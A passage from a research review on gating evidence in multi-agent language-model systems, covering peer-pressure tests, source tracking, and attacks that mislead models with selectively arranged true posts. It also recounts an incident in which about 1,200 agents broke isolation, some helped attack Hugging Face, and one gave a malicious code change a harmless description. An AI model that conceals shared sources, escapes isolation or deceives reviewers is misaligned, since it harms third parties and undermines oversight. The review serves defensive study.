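When errors were independent, the contracts requiring one or three agreeing tokens beat the pooling method, but they did no better than a program that counts tokens and ignores opinions. The contract requiring five did much worse than either, because all five labels agree in only about a third of trials. With five tokens in circulation, the majority always contains at least three, so a threshold of three has no effect on the final answer. When errors were shared, requiring more tokens gave no real protection.

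### Language models under pressure from their peers

The paper also applied the idea to real model answers to KAIROS, a set of questions that tests whether language models give in to their peers. GPT-4o answered 72.4% of 3,000 questions correctly alone, 67.8% after reading its peers' messages, and 69.8% when it could also reflect before answering. None of the messages carried a valid token, so the contract restored the model's original answer every time, and accuracy returned to 72.4%.

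The contract blocked 697 answer changes: 327 from right to wrong, 249 from wrong to right, and 121 between two wrong answers. The net gain was 78 right answers out of 3,000. A system that never showed the model its peers' messages would have scored the same and used less computation.

The test on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, did include evidence. Qwen2.5-7B had to decide whether research abstracts supported a claim, contradicted it, or gave too little information. A generator then wrote three messages, presented as a majority, that pushed for a different answer. The model read these messages and the retrieved passages, then gave its answer. The gate accepted this answer only if a separate verifying model had reached the same label from the passages, the answer cited the document behind that label, and the record was fresh, unaltered and tied to the right claim.

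| Answer used for 200 claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 49.0% |
| With retrieved passages, no pressure | 61.5% |
| With passages and pressure, no gate | 33.5% |
| With passages and pressure, accepted if it cites any retrieved document | 33.5% |
| With passages and pressure, full gate, original answer as fallback | 53.0% |
| With passages and pressure, full gate, pressured answer as fallback | 29.5% |

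Under pressure, the gate raised accuracy by 19.5 points over the same system without it. It raised accuracy by only 4 points over the model's original answers, and this result is inconclusive because the 95% interval runs from -1.5 to 9.5 points. The gate accepted 51 answers, of which 31 were right. Accepting them helped on 20 claims and hurt on 12.

The verifying model was the weak part. It gave a definite label for 54% of the claims, and half of those labels were wrong. In tuning, none of 45 settings met the target of 80% precision. The gate also could not approve a change to "too little information", which was the right answer for 77 of the claims. Retrieval without pressure did better than the gate, so keeping the misleading messages away from the model, where possible, would have helped more than filtering its answers afterwards.

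The last two rows of the table have the same 51 accepted answers and differ only in how the system handles the other 149 claims. In the last row, it uses an answer the model gave under pressure without any passages. Accuracy drops from 53.0% to 29.5%, so most of the protection came from the fallback used in the row above.

The peer messages were deliberately one-sided, and some referred to studies without identifying them. But the messages gave no confidence figures, so the test covers persuasion by a peer but not inflated confidence reports.

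### Telling the agent what to check next

A group can still revise its belief after a gate refuses a report. The gate in *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) also directs an agent to the evidence it still lacks. The agents review records, such as a software vulnerability report, and choose among conclusions of increasing strength.

Before the review, the designer or a model writes down the evidence routes for each conclusion. A route is a set of checks that together justify the conclusion, and a conclusion may have several routes. In one example, a company accepts a vulnerability report for investigation by either of two routes. Both require a description. The first also requires a severity rating and an advisory reviewed by a curator, while the second requires a link to a published advisory. If the agent finds that the curator never reviewed the advisory, the first route is closed but the second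 remains open.

A separate program records the result of every check and allows a conclusion only if the agent has completed a route to it or to a stronger one. The program then finds the strongest conclusion the agent can still reach within its remaining budget, and gives the agent a list of the checks needed for the open route to that conclusion that uses the least of that budget. In a version called completion, the program runs those checks itself if the agent stops early.

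In the server case, failed test requests from two locations might be enough to support "failed", and so might a stopped process with a matching error log. The single four-item list used earlier would require all of this evidence, even when half of it is enough.

Khosravi and Huo tested Qwen2.5-32B on 480 tasks built from public records on software security, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. A conclusion that the records supported scored 33.3, 66.7 or 100, depending on its strength. Any other result scored zero. The highest average the records allowed was 59.2.

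| System | Unjustified conclusions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that sees the routes and its own results, no gate | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| Gate only | 0% | 30.1 |
| Gate and directions | 0% | 45.5 |
| Gate, directions and completion | 0% | 59.2 |

Even when shown its requirements, the ungated agent reported a conclusion in 67 cases where its own results had ruled out every way to support it. The gate alone prevented this but lowered the score by about 8 points, because agents tended to stop before they had the evidence for a stronger conclusion. Adding the directions and the extra checks raised the score by more than the gate had lowered it.

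The zeros follow from the design. Khosravi and Huo prove that no behaviour by the agent can get a conclusion past the gate without a completed route, provided the program itself is trustworthy. The remaining risk has two sources:

$$\Pr(\text{user sees a wrong conclusion}) \le \Pr(\text{rules are wrong}) + \Pr(\text{a recorded check is wrong})$$

In the main test, the routes were also the scoring standard and the checks were exact, so both terms were zero before the test began.

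They also prove that completion finds the strongest conclusion the records support, if the rules are correct, the checks are exact, the program knows where to look, and the budget covers every relevant check. In one constructed case, the budget of three checks was too small to cover them all. The program used it up on a strong conclusion that turned out to be false and ended up with the weakest conclusion, although a true one of middle strength needed only two checks.

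### When a model judges the evidence

On another 240 tasks, Khosravi and Huo replaced some of the exact checks with a language model's reading of a text.

| System | Unjustified conclusions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.2% | 58.5 |
| Gate only | 1.7% | 47.4 |
| Gate and directions | 4.6% | 57.5 |
| Gate and directions, two agreeing judgements | 0.8% | 55.1 |

With directions, the gated agent did no better than the ungated one on either measure. Directions led to more judgements, about a tenth of the accepted judgements were wrong, and the gate treated each wrong one as a fact. Requiring a second judgement that agreed with the first reduced the share of wrong judgements to 2.7%, but it also lowered the score slightly and added about one model call per task.

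Faulty rules had a similar effect in a study of US clinical-trial reporting. A language model turned the regulation into routes, and agents applied them to 600 trial registrations. Judged against an independent tracker, the ungated agent drew no unsupported conclusions, while the full system drew them in 3.2% of cases. The full system still scored higher, at 47.7 compared with 31.2. Running every check let it reach stronger conclusions, including wrong ones that the faulty rules allowed. In a larger run on 1,999 registrations, 55 of the 70 unsupported conclusions involved certifications that can extend the reporting deadline. The generated rules had left out these certifications.

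None of these tests included an agent that lies about its confidence. If such an agent could only request checks, its confidence would have no effect on the gate. If it could also supply judgements as evidence, each lie would count as a wrong recorded check.

### Counting separate sources before a risky action

Some errors are harmful enough to justify a much stricter gate. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) presents one for agents that repair cloud systems, where a wrong action can damage a working database.

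They begin with a reason not to count agreeing agents. If $N$ agents make errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, the group carries as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. In He and Yu's model of debate, the correlation rises as the agents adopt each other's views, and the effective number falls towards one.

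The gate counts failure domains, which are parts of the measuring equipment that one fault could affect as a whole, such as the network path that carries database queries. If an action needs proofs from $k$ non-overlapping domains, $k-1$ faulty domains can't certify a false condition by themselves. Ten agents that read the same dashboard supply proof from only one domain.

In a second test, the gate allows an action only if it is safe under every explanation not ruled out by enough separate domains. Otherwise the gate requests a read-only probe or passes the case to a person. Suppose the main copy of a database stops answering queries. Promoting a backup copy restores service if the main copy has crashed, but if it is still running behind a broken network link, promoting the backup creates two main copies that accept conflicting changes. The gate should defer while both explanations remain,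 even if a crash is more likely.

In a pilot with five language models and 40 incidents, the gate's strict early version allowed no unsafe action but also blocked all 19 repairs that the incidents called for. It discarded 140 of the 284 proofs that the models submitted and ran no probes. Doing nothing was presumably right in the other 21 incidents, so a gate that refused every action would also have handled those correctly.

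He and Yu responded with three changes. Models now submit proofs in a fixed format and can retry after an error, the gate can run probes, and it has an optional setting to complete short proofs itself. They report no unsafe actions in their later tests when the system's assumptions held, which include a correct list of possible faults and a correct map of the failure domains. They say an incomplete proof causes a delay that the agents can recover from. They labelled all the benchmark cases themselves.

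For a small system with a few clear signals, they recommend an ordinary fixed program over a language model because it is faster and more reliable. Models become useful when a proof takes several steps through many rules. With at least 80 background rules and proofs of two to four steps, the gate's own search reached its limit and admitted none of eight cases. Checking a proof that a model had already found took under a third of a millisecond.

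The pilot measured how well models prove their diagnoses, and no model was asked to overstate its confidence. The gate ignores stated confidence when it counts domains, so an agent would gain nothing by inflating it. To get an unsafe action through, the agent would need false readings from several domains or an error in the system's model of possible faults.

### Confidence inside an evidence score

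A gate can check evidence carefully and still allow inflated confidence. *LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) applies a gate to questions about labour law in Bangladesh. One agent argues for the worker and another for the employer, and both may cite only from a shared list of passages that other agents have retrieved. The two arguing agents have no search tool, so the system can enforce this restriction without relying on instructions.

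Each claim then gets a trust score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{trust} = 0.35\,v + 0.25\,f + 0.20\,p + 0.20\,c$$

Here $v$ is the share of cited passages that appear on the list, and $f$ is the share of quotations that match the source word for word. The third term, $p$, reflects how the system retrieved the passages, and $c$ is the advocate's stated confidence. A claim without evidence scores zero, even if the advocate states a confidence of 0.99.

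Confidence can still decide a borderline case. A claim whose citations and quotations are all genuine, but whose passages have a retrieval score of 0.3, scores 0.76 with a stated confidence of 0.5 and 0.86 with a stated confidence of 1.0. If the threshold were 0.8, the advocate could get the claim accepted just by raising its stated confidence. Dropping the confidence term would remove this weakness, and the other three weights could be rescaled to add up to 1.

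The system sets its threshold using conformal risk control, a statistical method that limits the expected rate of wrongly accepted claims. Given $n$ claims that people have already marked right or wrong, it chooses the lowest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the rate of wrongly accepted claims in that sample and $\alpha$ is the target. With 100 marked claims and a target of 10%, the sample rate can be at most 9.1%. If no threshold qualifies, the gate rejects every claim.

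On 500 questions in Bangla, the system wrongly accepted unsupported claims at a rate of 8.1%, within its target of 10%. Its answers scored 0.862 for relevance, compared with 0.815 to 0.839 for three other retrieval systems. The relevance score measures whether answers address the question, not whether they state the law correctly.

The 10% limit applies only if future claims are statistically similar to the marked ones. An advocate that started reporting 1.0 for everything after the designers had set the threshold would break that condition. The two advocates argue for opposite sides, but their roles don't include overstating confidence, so the 8.1% doesn't measure how well the gate would work against an advocate that did.

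### Finding one persistent lie in a good record

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* tests a trust estimator for vehicles that share what they detect. In the attack, one compromised vehicle deliberately hides a real object or invents a false one, and reports everything else correctly. It may also lie about which areas it can see, but the attack doesn't consist of raising a confidence score.

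Averaging over all reports hides this attacker, as it hid the agent that lied on one question in ten. Suppose a vehicle has made 100 correct reports about other objects and ten false reports about one oncoming car. A simple estimate that starts from one success and one failure gives 101/112, or 90% trust. The same estimate using only the reports about that car gives 1/12, or 8%. The estimator, called SABER, keeps separate records for suspicious pairs of a vehicle and an object, and uses the lowest resulting score to limit the vehicle's overall trust.

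Keeping a full record for every pair would turn many ordinary detection errors into alarms. SABER therefore screens them first with a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ell_t)$$

The step $\ell_t$ is $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ when a report conflicts with the shared picture and $\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$ when it doesn't, where $p_0$ is the normal rate of conflicts and $p_1$ is a higher, suspicious rate. With rates of 5% and 50%, for example, each conflict adds 2.3 and each normal report subtracts 0.64. If the limit were 5, three conflicts in a row would start a closer assessment, but normal reports would cancel out occasional errors. The limit comes from attack-free data.

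In the closer assessment, SABER compares the suspected vehicle's reports only with those of the other vehicles, so its past reports can't support its present ones. It weights each comparison in proportion to $|2q-1|$, where $q$ is the other vehicles' trust that the object exists. This factor is 0.9 when the others are 95% sure and zero when they are evenly split, in which case the report counts neither for nor against the vehicle.

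The paper compares SABER with earlier defences on OPV2V, a set of simulated driving scenes. SABER's score for separating attackers from honest vehicles, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect, was up to 0.427 higher than that of MATE, which pools a vehicle's record across objects. Against one type of attack that invents objects, SABER detected up to 96 percentage points more attackers than one rival defence and up to 67 points more than another, with fewer false alarms. These are the largest gains rather than typical ones. They measure how well SABER detects attackers and don't show that the vehicles then reach a correct view of the road.

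SABER checks an agent's reports against those of other agents and requires no supporting record, so it isn't an evidence gate. It could complement a gate by catching an agent whose evidence looks sound but repeatedly contradicts the other agents' evidence. Despite the paper's title, one isolated lie would probably escape it, since the screening relies on repeated conflicts over the same object. It also needs other vehicles that can see the object. The threat model allows only one compromised vehicle and excludes the case where that vehicle withholds a sighting by claiming the object is outside its view.

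## Evidence that passes the gate and still misleads

SABER catches a vehicle that sends false reports because other vehicles see the same road and report something different. An evidence gate's contradiction check likewise works only if an admitted reading conflicts with the claim. Sometimes none does, even though the group's conclusion is wrong. Several agents may submit copies of one record, an agent may submit only the true records that favour its claim, or an agent with good data of its own may repeat another agent's unsupported figure. Every item can be genuine and recent in these cases, so counting valid items won't reveal the problem.

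### Many reports, one source

Coverage describes a single report and doesn't show whether two reports rest on the same items. Suppose four agents each report that the server has failed and attach the same complete set of readings. Such sets have been right 95% of the time. The gate admits all four reports. If the group then adds up their log-odds, it reaches odds of about 130,000 to 1 and is 99.999% sure of the failure. No agent exaggerated, but the group inflated its confidence by counting the same readings four times. It should be 95% sure, because it has only one set of readings.

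Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls such extra reports epistemic Sybils, after the Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as many. If $\Theta$ is the true state of the world and $R$ the reports a group has already admitted, a further report $Z$ is an epistemic Sybil when

$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0$$

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much somebody who has read $R$ can still learn about $\Theta$ from $Z$. A report can have a new author, new wording and a new argument and still add nothing. An honest agent can produce such a report by summarising a colleague's findings.

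The reports alone don't show whether one agent copied another. Suppose two agents, each right 70% of the time, both report that the server has failed, and failure was as likely as not beforehand. The probability of failure is 70% if the second agent copied the first, and 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%, if it took its own reading. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same probability in both cases, so in at least one of them it will be off by 7.2 percentage points or more.

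Bara measured the effect with a small language model that read short memos about fictional companies. Each memo gave three figures, from which the model had to calculate the quarter's total revenue. True revenue averaged 500, and the memos' figures were typically off by about 50. In each of 300 simulated worlds, the model produced up to 32 separate reports on one memo. A program combined these reports into an estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

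The naive version of the program treated every report as an independent observation. Its interval contained the truth in 94.0% of worlds with one report, but in only 26.3% with 32 reports. The extra reports reduced the typical error of their average only from about 96 to 87, but they narrowed the interval so much that the typical error of the program's estimate was 5.5 times as large as the program indicated. A version that tracked which memo each report came from produced intervals that contained the truth in 85.0% to 94.0% of worlds.

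The problem was that the reports shared a source, not that there were many of them. When all 16 reports came from one memo, the naive intervals contained the truth 40.0% of the time and the tracked ones 86.0%. When the 16 reports came from 16 different memos, both contained it 92.7% of the time.

### How a program tracks common origin

Tracking requires a record of what each agent had access to when it wrote its report. Bara describes this record as a graph, with arrows from observations and documents, through the agents that used them, to the reports. Following the arrows backwards from a report leads to its roots, the original evidence it depends on. The program first combines the reports that share a root, then adds the results from different roots.

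Sharing a root doesn't make every later report worthless, because a second reader may correct the first one's mistakes. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the source's own error and $\nu^2$ the variance of the error each agent adds when reading it. If the agents misread independently, $m$ reports on one source have a combined precision of

$$J_m = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2/m}$$

Adding readers shrinks only the second term, so the precision never exceeds $1/\sigma^2$. If both variances are 1, a single report has a precision of 0.5, four reports on the same source have a combined precision of 0.8, and a thousand have just under 1. Four reports on four separate sources would have 2.

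The agents in the experiment were runs of one model and tended to make the same mistake on the same memo, with an estimated correlation of 0.72 between their errors. On those figures, 32 reports on a memo are worth about 1.2 independent reports, compared with about 2.8 if the misreadings had been independent. A version of the program that allowed for the correlation produced intervals that contained the truth in 94.0% to 95.3% of worlds. Bara labels this result exploratory because the decision to test the correction came after the simpler version had fallen short. The correlation was estimated from 100 separate worlds, which makes the improvement more convincing.

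Comparing the wording of reports is a poor substitute for tracking their sources. In another test, four reports came from either one memo or four, and a program rewrote their explanations in similar or different vocabulary without changing the estimates. A filter that grouped similar texts produced 1.4 more groups on average when the vocabulary differed, but only 0.04 more when the reports came from four memos instead of one, a difference that could be chance. At every possible similarity threshold, the filter either merged at least 84.6% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo. The rewriting was deliberately artificial, so these rates don't indicate how often such a filter would misgroup ordinary reports.

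These results come from one small model, one kind of document, and a task the model did not do very well. Its arithmetic mistakes were typically larger than the errors in the memos. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but 32 perfect readings of a wrong memo would still repeat the memo's error.

### Why agents gain by hiding a shared source

A rule that gives more weight to separate sources also gives agents a reason to conceal shared ones. In the example with both variances at 1, four agents might read the same log while a fifth takes its own reading. If the four name the log, their combined precision is 0.8 against the fifth agent's 0.5, which gives them 62% of the total weight. If each presents the log as its own observation, their combined precision rises to 2.0 and their share to 80%. The fourth agent to report adds 0.05 to the group's precision if it names the log and 0.5 if it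 doesn't.

When agents declare their own sources, they can therefore misreport them, just as they can misreport their confidence. Bara leaves open the problem of designing rules under which no agent gains by doing so. One candidate is a cryptographic proof that two reports have no recorded source in common. A journalist, for instance, could use such a proof to show that two informants are different people without naming either. A gate that takes the readings itself avoids the problem for those readings, because their origin is known.

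Even honestly kept records can be incomplete. Two sensors with separate logs may suffer from the same interference. A language model asked only to rephrase a report may add something it learned in training, which makes the training data an unrecorded source. Bara used fictional companies to rule this out, and checked that the model couldn't estimate revenue from a company's name alone. A group that can't find out how far its sources overlap can use a cautious method such as covariance intersection, but that method still uses whatever precision an agent claims.

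### True reports that suggest a false conclusion

Tracking sources doesn't help when each record has its own origin and the agent chooses which ones to send. Suppose a healthy server drops 1% of requests and a failed server drops them all. If an agent makes three requests and all three fail, the evidence favours "failed" by a million to one. If it makes 300 requests and attaches only three that failed, the evidence favours "failed" by about 1.7 to 1, because a healthy server has a 58% chance of dropping at least three. The three attached records are identical in both cases, so they don't show how the agent selected them, even though their weight depends on it.

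Groups of agents can do the same with news. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, define the attack by two conditions. Every fragment of the evidence $\mathcal{E}$ must be true by itself, and together the fragments must make a fabricated explanation $H_f$ more believable than the real one $H_r$:

$$P(H_f \mid \mathcal{E}) > P(H_r \mid \mathcal{E})$$

The colluding agents choose and arrange true statements about an event, then post them from accounts they control. They leave the reader to infer the false conclusion and never present it as an established fact.

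Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 rumours from six events discussed on Twitter. Fourteen models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families acted as analysts summarising the news for a user. Each model first read the posts without knowing the rumour and recorded its conclusions and confidence, then judged whether the posts supported the rumour. Every model did this five times per rumour.

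The commercial models accepted the rumour 74.4% of the time on average, compared with 70.3% for models that anyone can download. Twelve of the 14 models accepted it more than 65% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, prepared all the misleading material, so the attacker didn't need a model as capable as the models that processed it.

In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the model reported a confidence of at least 0.8 in its first summary and then accepted the rumour in at least half of the runs. A confidence-weighted vote would give these mistaken reports a great deal of weight, although the errors were not deliberate.

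| Event | Rumour | What the posts contained | Readers that accepted it | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Hebdo attack | A particular police officer was the first victim | He was present near the start, and later reports confirmed his death | 5 of 5 | Accepted |
| Sydney siege | There were 13 hostages in the café | People were visible inside, and a count of 13 appeared | 3 of 5 | Accepted |
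| Germanwings crash | The plane vanished from radar at 9.39 | Radar contact ended, and a timestamp read 9.39 | 5 of 5 | Accepted |
| Ottawa shooting | The suspect was a convert to Islam | Religious materials, a change in behaviour, and a mention of conversion | 4 of 5 | Rejected |
| Putin's absence | Journalists had to stay in Moscow for a major announcement | Journalists were asked to stay, and sources mentioned a briefing | 2 of 5 | Rejected |

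The officer's case shows the gap most clearly. The officer was present when the attack began and died in it, but that doesn't establish that the officer was the first to die. In other examples, the posts come close to stating the rumour, so accepting it is a much smaller step. A rumour can also turn out to be true. The acceptance rates therefore measure how often models treated a claim as supported when no single post established it, which is not quite the same as how often they believed something false.

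### Why voting and review did not correct it

A majority vote among five readers still accepted more than half of the rumours. Another language model, acting as a judge, saw the original posts as well as the five readers' reports and reasons, and also accepted more than half.

Voting was unlikely to help. By Condorcet's jury theorem, when independent voters are each more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group is wrong more often. If five readers each independently accepted a rumour with a probability of 74%, a majority would accept it 89% of the time. These readers were not independent, since all five had read the same posts, so their agreement was closer to 32 reports on one memo than to five investigations. The judge had no new evidence, only the same posts and five explanations of why the rumour seemed right. It could still have noticed the missing link, and it did reject the claim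 in the Ottawa case.

The two papers on this attack appear to be versions of one work. They share five authors, the name of the method, the set of rumours and the number of models. *Lying with Truths*, which came first, gives the same 74.4% for commercial models and 70.6% for the others, and reports that the attack deceived more than 60% of downstream judges. Treating the papers as independent confirmations would be another case of double counting. The earlier paper also reports that reasoning models were easier to mislead than ordinary ones, so a judge that reasons for longer isn't an obvious remedy.

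The later paper offers a partial defence, a program that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim. A language model first separates what each post says from what a reader would have to assume. The program then drops the assumptions and checks whether any support is left. Giving four models the result raised the accuracy of their decisions to accept or reject claims by between 5.6 and 29.0 percentage points, on a sample that also included ordinary claims.

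This is stricter than the related coverage check, and it can reject true, well-supported conclusions because they don't appear in any single record. For example, records of a stopped process and a missing heartbeat may together justify "failed", even though neither contains that conclusion. Hu and colleagues found that their check separated rumours from ordinary claims better when the claim concerned one fact, such as a count or a name. About three quarters of the rumours in their sample concerned a single fact.

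To find out which posts persuaded readers, they also looked for the post that most increased belief in the rumour when shown alone. Removing that post weakened belief more than removing a random one. But in artificial worlds where the researchers knew every fact, valid evidence produced much the same pattern. A post that changes a reader's mind may therefore be the misleading one or the most informative one. Leave-one-out weighting has the same problem.

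When the evidence comes from a server, a gate can stop the agent from choosing which results to report. It can require the result of every request in the last ten minutes, or send the requests itself. Selective reporting of public news is much harder to catch because there is no complete list for the gate to require.

### An unsupported figure with a supported agent behind it

In the mobile-network example from *6G Reasoning Agent Societies*, the second agent's own counters indicated a load of about 35. After reading the first agent's unsupported figure of 70, the second agent reported 52, and the audit passed that report.

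The paper proves that this isn't an accident of the example. Let $N_v$ measure how far agent $v$'s messages depart from what its own data would lead one to expect, and let $N_{\text{joint}}$ measure the same departure for all the agents' messages taken together. Then

$$N_{\text{joint}} = \sum_v N_v + \Phi$$

where $\Phi$ is the total correlation, a measure of how strongly the messages depend on each other. It is zero only if the messages are independent. An audit that scores agents one at a time gives the sum and leaves out $\Phi$. A better model of what each agent ought to report doesn't recover it, because $\Phi$ doesn't depend on those expectations.

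According to the paper, the missing part can be up to 23% of the whole. Its trust measure divides the precision that agents claim by this departure, so leaving out 23% makes the group look about 30% more trustworthy than it is. But dependence alone doesn't prove that one agent copied another, so a high $\Phi$ is a reason to look more closely. Two agents that read the same counters will also send related messages, and both agents in the example monitor the movement of phones between cells.

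The error can also start to look like corroboration. The second agent raised its own figure from 35 to 52, about halfway to the first agent's 70. If a third agent with the same counters read the 52 and weighted it equally with its own 35, it would report 43. The record would no longer include the first agent's 70, and two agents with proper access would agree that the load was well above what their counters indicated.

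Two precautions seem worthwhile, though the paper tests neither. If a fixed rule turns counters into a score, the gate can apply that rule to the attached counters and detect that they give 35 instead of 52. If there is no such rule, agents can record their own figures before they read anyone else's. In Liu's trials, a model that had answered before seeing a planted error was less likely to repeat it. The provenance record should also list the messages an agent had read. It would then trace the 52 to two sources, one of which is the unsupported 70.

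### A false premise shared by 1,200 agents

In July 2026, a large group of agents at OpenAI based its plans on a mistaken belief about how a test would be scored. The main account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

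OpenAI had given each agent a computer-security task. The agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret code, called a flag, and submit it as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to help attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely because they hoped to learn how the scoring worked.

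Many of the tasks were impossible, so the agents looked for another way to get the flags. One suggested calculating them from information in the paper describing the test. Another agent obtained the real flag from its own target and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. This was some evidence for the idea, because the second agent had checked it against the target and not just the first agent's message.

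The agents also believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in an unintended way. They based this on their reading of the same paper and on their instructions, which said that they would fail if they used another approach. By the morning of 9 July, an agent was telling a newcomer this as fact and describing the scorer as "STRICT_CAUSAL". Agents warned each other not to look at the calculated flags because they thought that even seeing one would disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, and that the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

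The belief was reasonable, and hard for the agents to test. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others how it had scored. Some agents left behind scripts that would send a message when a process read the flag file. A few worked, confirming that something was checking the flags. But a scorer has to read the flag whether or not it also reads transcripts, so the messages weren't evidence either way.

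A gate that accepted any relevant, authentic document would probably have let this belief through. The paper was genuine and described the right test, but it couldn't establish how OpenAI had set the test up that week. A coverage list that required a record from the running system, such as its scoring settings, would have left the claim unproven.

The number of agents that agreed adds very little evidence. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model. The investigators describe how some of the others reasoned about the scorer, and those agents were relying on the same paper. As with the memos, many copies of a model reading one document are likely to misread it in the same way.

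### Signed messages and unchecked claims

On 13 July, after one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages. Each published a public key under its name and signed each later message, so that others could check that the key and the message came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published keys that day, and they sent 429 signed messages. Other agents verified some of the signatures, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

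Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, interprets the incident using research on how people communicate in disasters. When normal channels fail, people gather on whatever channel remains, improvise rules for it, and come to rely on each other's word. In the incident, Simon writes, "the agreement grew without the evidence growing". Simon distinguishes whether a group coordinates well, whether its beliefs are accurate, and whether it stays within its authorised task. The signatures could help only with coordination. A valid signature shows who sent a message, but the sender may be repeating something nobody has checked.

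Simon had earlier studied a human parallel in WhatsApp rumours during a kidnapping in Israel, when a military order kept official information from the public. People were more willing to believe an unverified message if it appeared to come from an authority, and one rumour gained credibility because it was worded like a military spokesperson's statement. During the siege of the Westgate mall in Nairobi, people could and did check many claims against what they saw. Simon concludes that a crowd corrects itself only when it can check a claim and has a reason to.

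The belief about the scorer was already established on 9 July, four days before the first signature, and most of the agents had stopped running by 13 July. The signed messages that the investigators describe dealt with plans, permissions and a question. So the incident isn't a case of signatures making a false claim more persuasive, and it doesn't test whether signing earlier would have changed anything. Simon acknowledges that the record doesn't show whether signing improved coordination.

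This one incident, studied after the event, shows that agents can build identity checks, confirm some claims by real tests, and still organise days of work around a claim that none of them is known to have verified. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the groups that questioned a similar premise and dropped it. There was also no comparison group, so any view of what a gate would have prevented is a guess. The agents' mistake was a shared premise, and the published record contains no sign that an agent persuaded the others by overstating a confidence figure.

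Simon's reading is also one step further from the events, because Simon relied on published accounts; the full transcripts are not public. Simon then matched concepts from earlier research to behaviour that the investigators had already singled out. Simon notes that there is no way to measure from the record how often agents challenged a wrong claim instead of adopting it.

The investigators could read only a small part of the transcripts they had, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to search and summarise the rest. They write that they can't rule out that it misled them, although Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage. The more visible problem was the model's analysis, which Wijk described as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue,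 watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The article also notes that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation.

An example in the report shows how an error can reach the people checking for it. One agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, and the model that summarised the transcript didn't clearly say that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first summary might have made the act sound too serious, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

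## Stale evidence, unresolved contradictions and late checks

A record of the scoring settings could have corrected the OpenAI agents' belief, but only if the record was current and the agents accepted it over what they already believed. An evidence gate's staleness and contradiction checks are supposed to ensure both. These checks are easy to write as formulas, but to run them, the gate has to detect that a new record affects an old one, determine which is newer, and reread its sources before the group acts.

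### New evidence that never mentions the old

A user tells an assistant that they cycle to work, and months later that they have broken a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it should change the assistant's advice about the week's commute. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 such cases for *STALE*. The new message concerns either the same fact as the old one, such as the city the user lives in, or a related fact, as with the broken leg.

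Each system then had to answer three questions. The first figure in each table cell is the accuracy when the new message was about the same fact, and the second is the accuracy when it was about a related fact.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | LightMem | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the old fact still hold? | 92% / 69% | 52.5% / 21.5% | 91% / 89% |
| A request that assumes it does | 30% / 14% | 1% / 0.5% | 78% / 75% |
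| A request that mentions neither message | 71% / 55% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 32% / 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was the best of nine models that read the conversation history directly. The memory systems LightMem and CUPMEM were tested with the older GPT-4o mini.

LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the first two kinds of question, but ranked the old evidence first in more than 84% of them. The problem began when it stored the new message. In 60.5% of cases, the old entry was among the three that LightMem recalled for comparison. It judged that only 3.3% of these old entries needed an update, so it marked the right entry for revision in about 2% of all cases. That figure comes from one memory system running one small model, so it isn't an estimate for memory systems in general.

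The related-fact cases are also a problem for gates. SEPM's contradiction check compares values stored under the same key. Suppose the shared memory holds "the server is healthy" and a new maintenance record shows that electricians have cut the power to the building. The check finds no conflict because the two facts have different keys. To catch the conflict, either the designer must list such dependencies in advance or a model must infer them.

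CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, uses a model to check memory entries in related areas whenever a new message arrives. The model marks each entry keep, stale, replace or unknown. "Unknown" means that the old value is no longer safe to use but nobody has supplied a new one. The prototype scored 68.0% overall, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o mini without it, but did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on requests that mentioned neither message. Every test case contained a real conflict, so these scores don't show how often CUPMEM retires a memory that is still true, which in a gate would remove sound evidence.

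### Two versions of one fact

Even an obvious conflict can mislead an agent if the program shows it both versions. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses public facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a cyclist's team. In 468 test questions about the current value, an ordinary similarity search returned an outdated version first 53% of the time, because the old and new statements match the question about equally well. When the more recent of the two best matches was put first, the current version came first 92.5% of the time.

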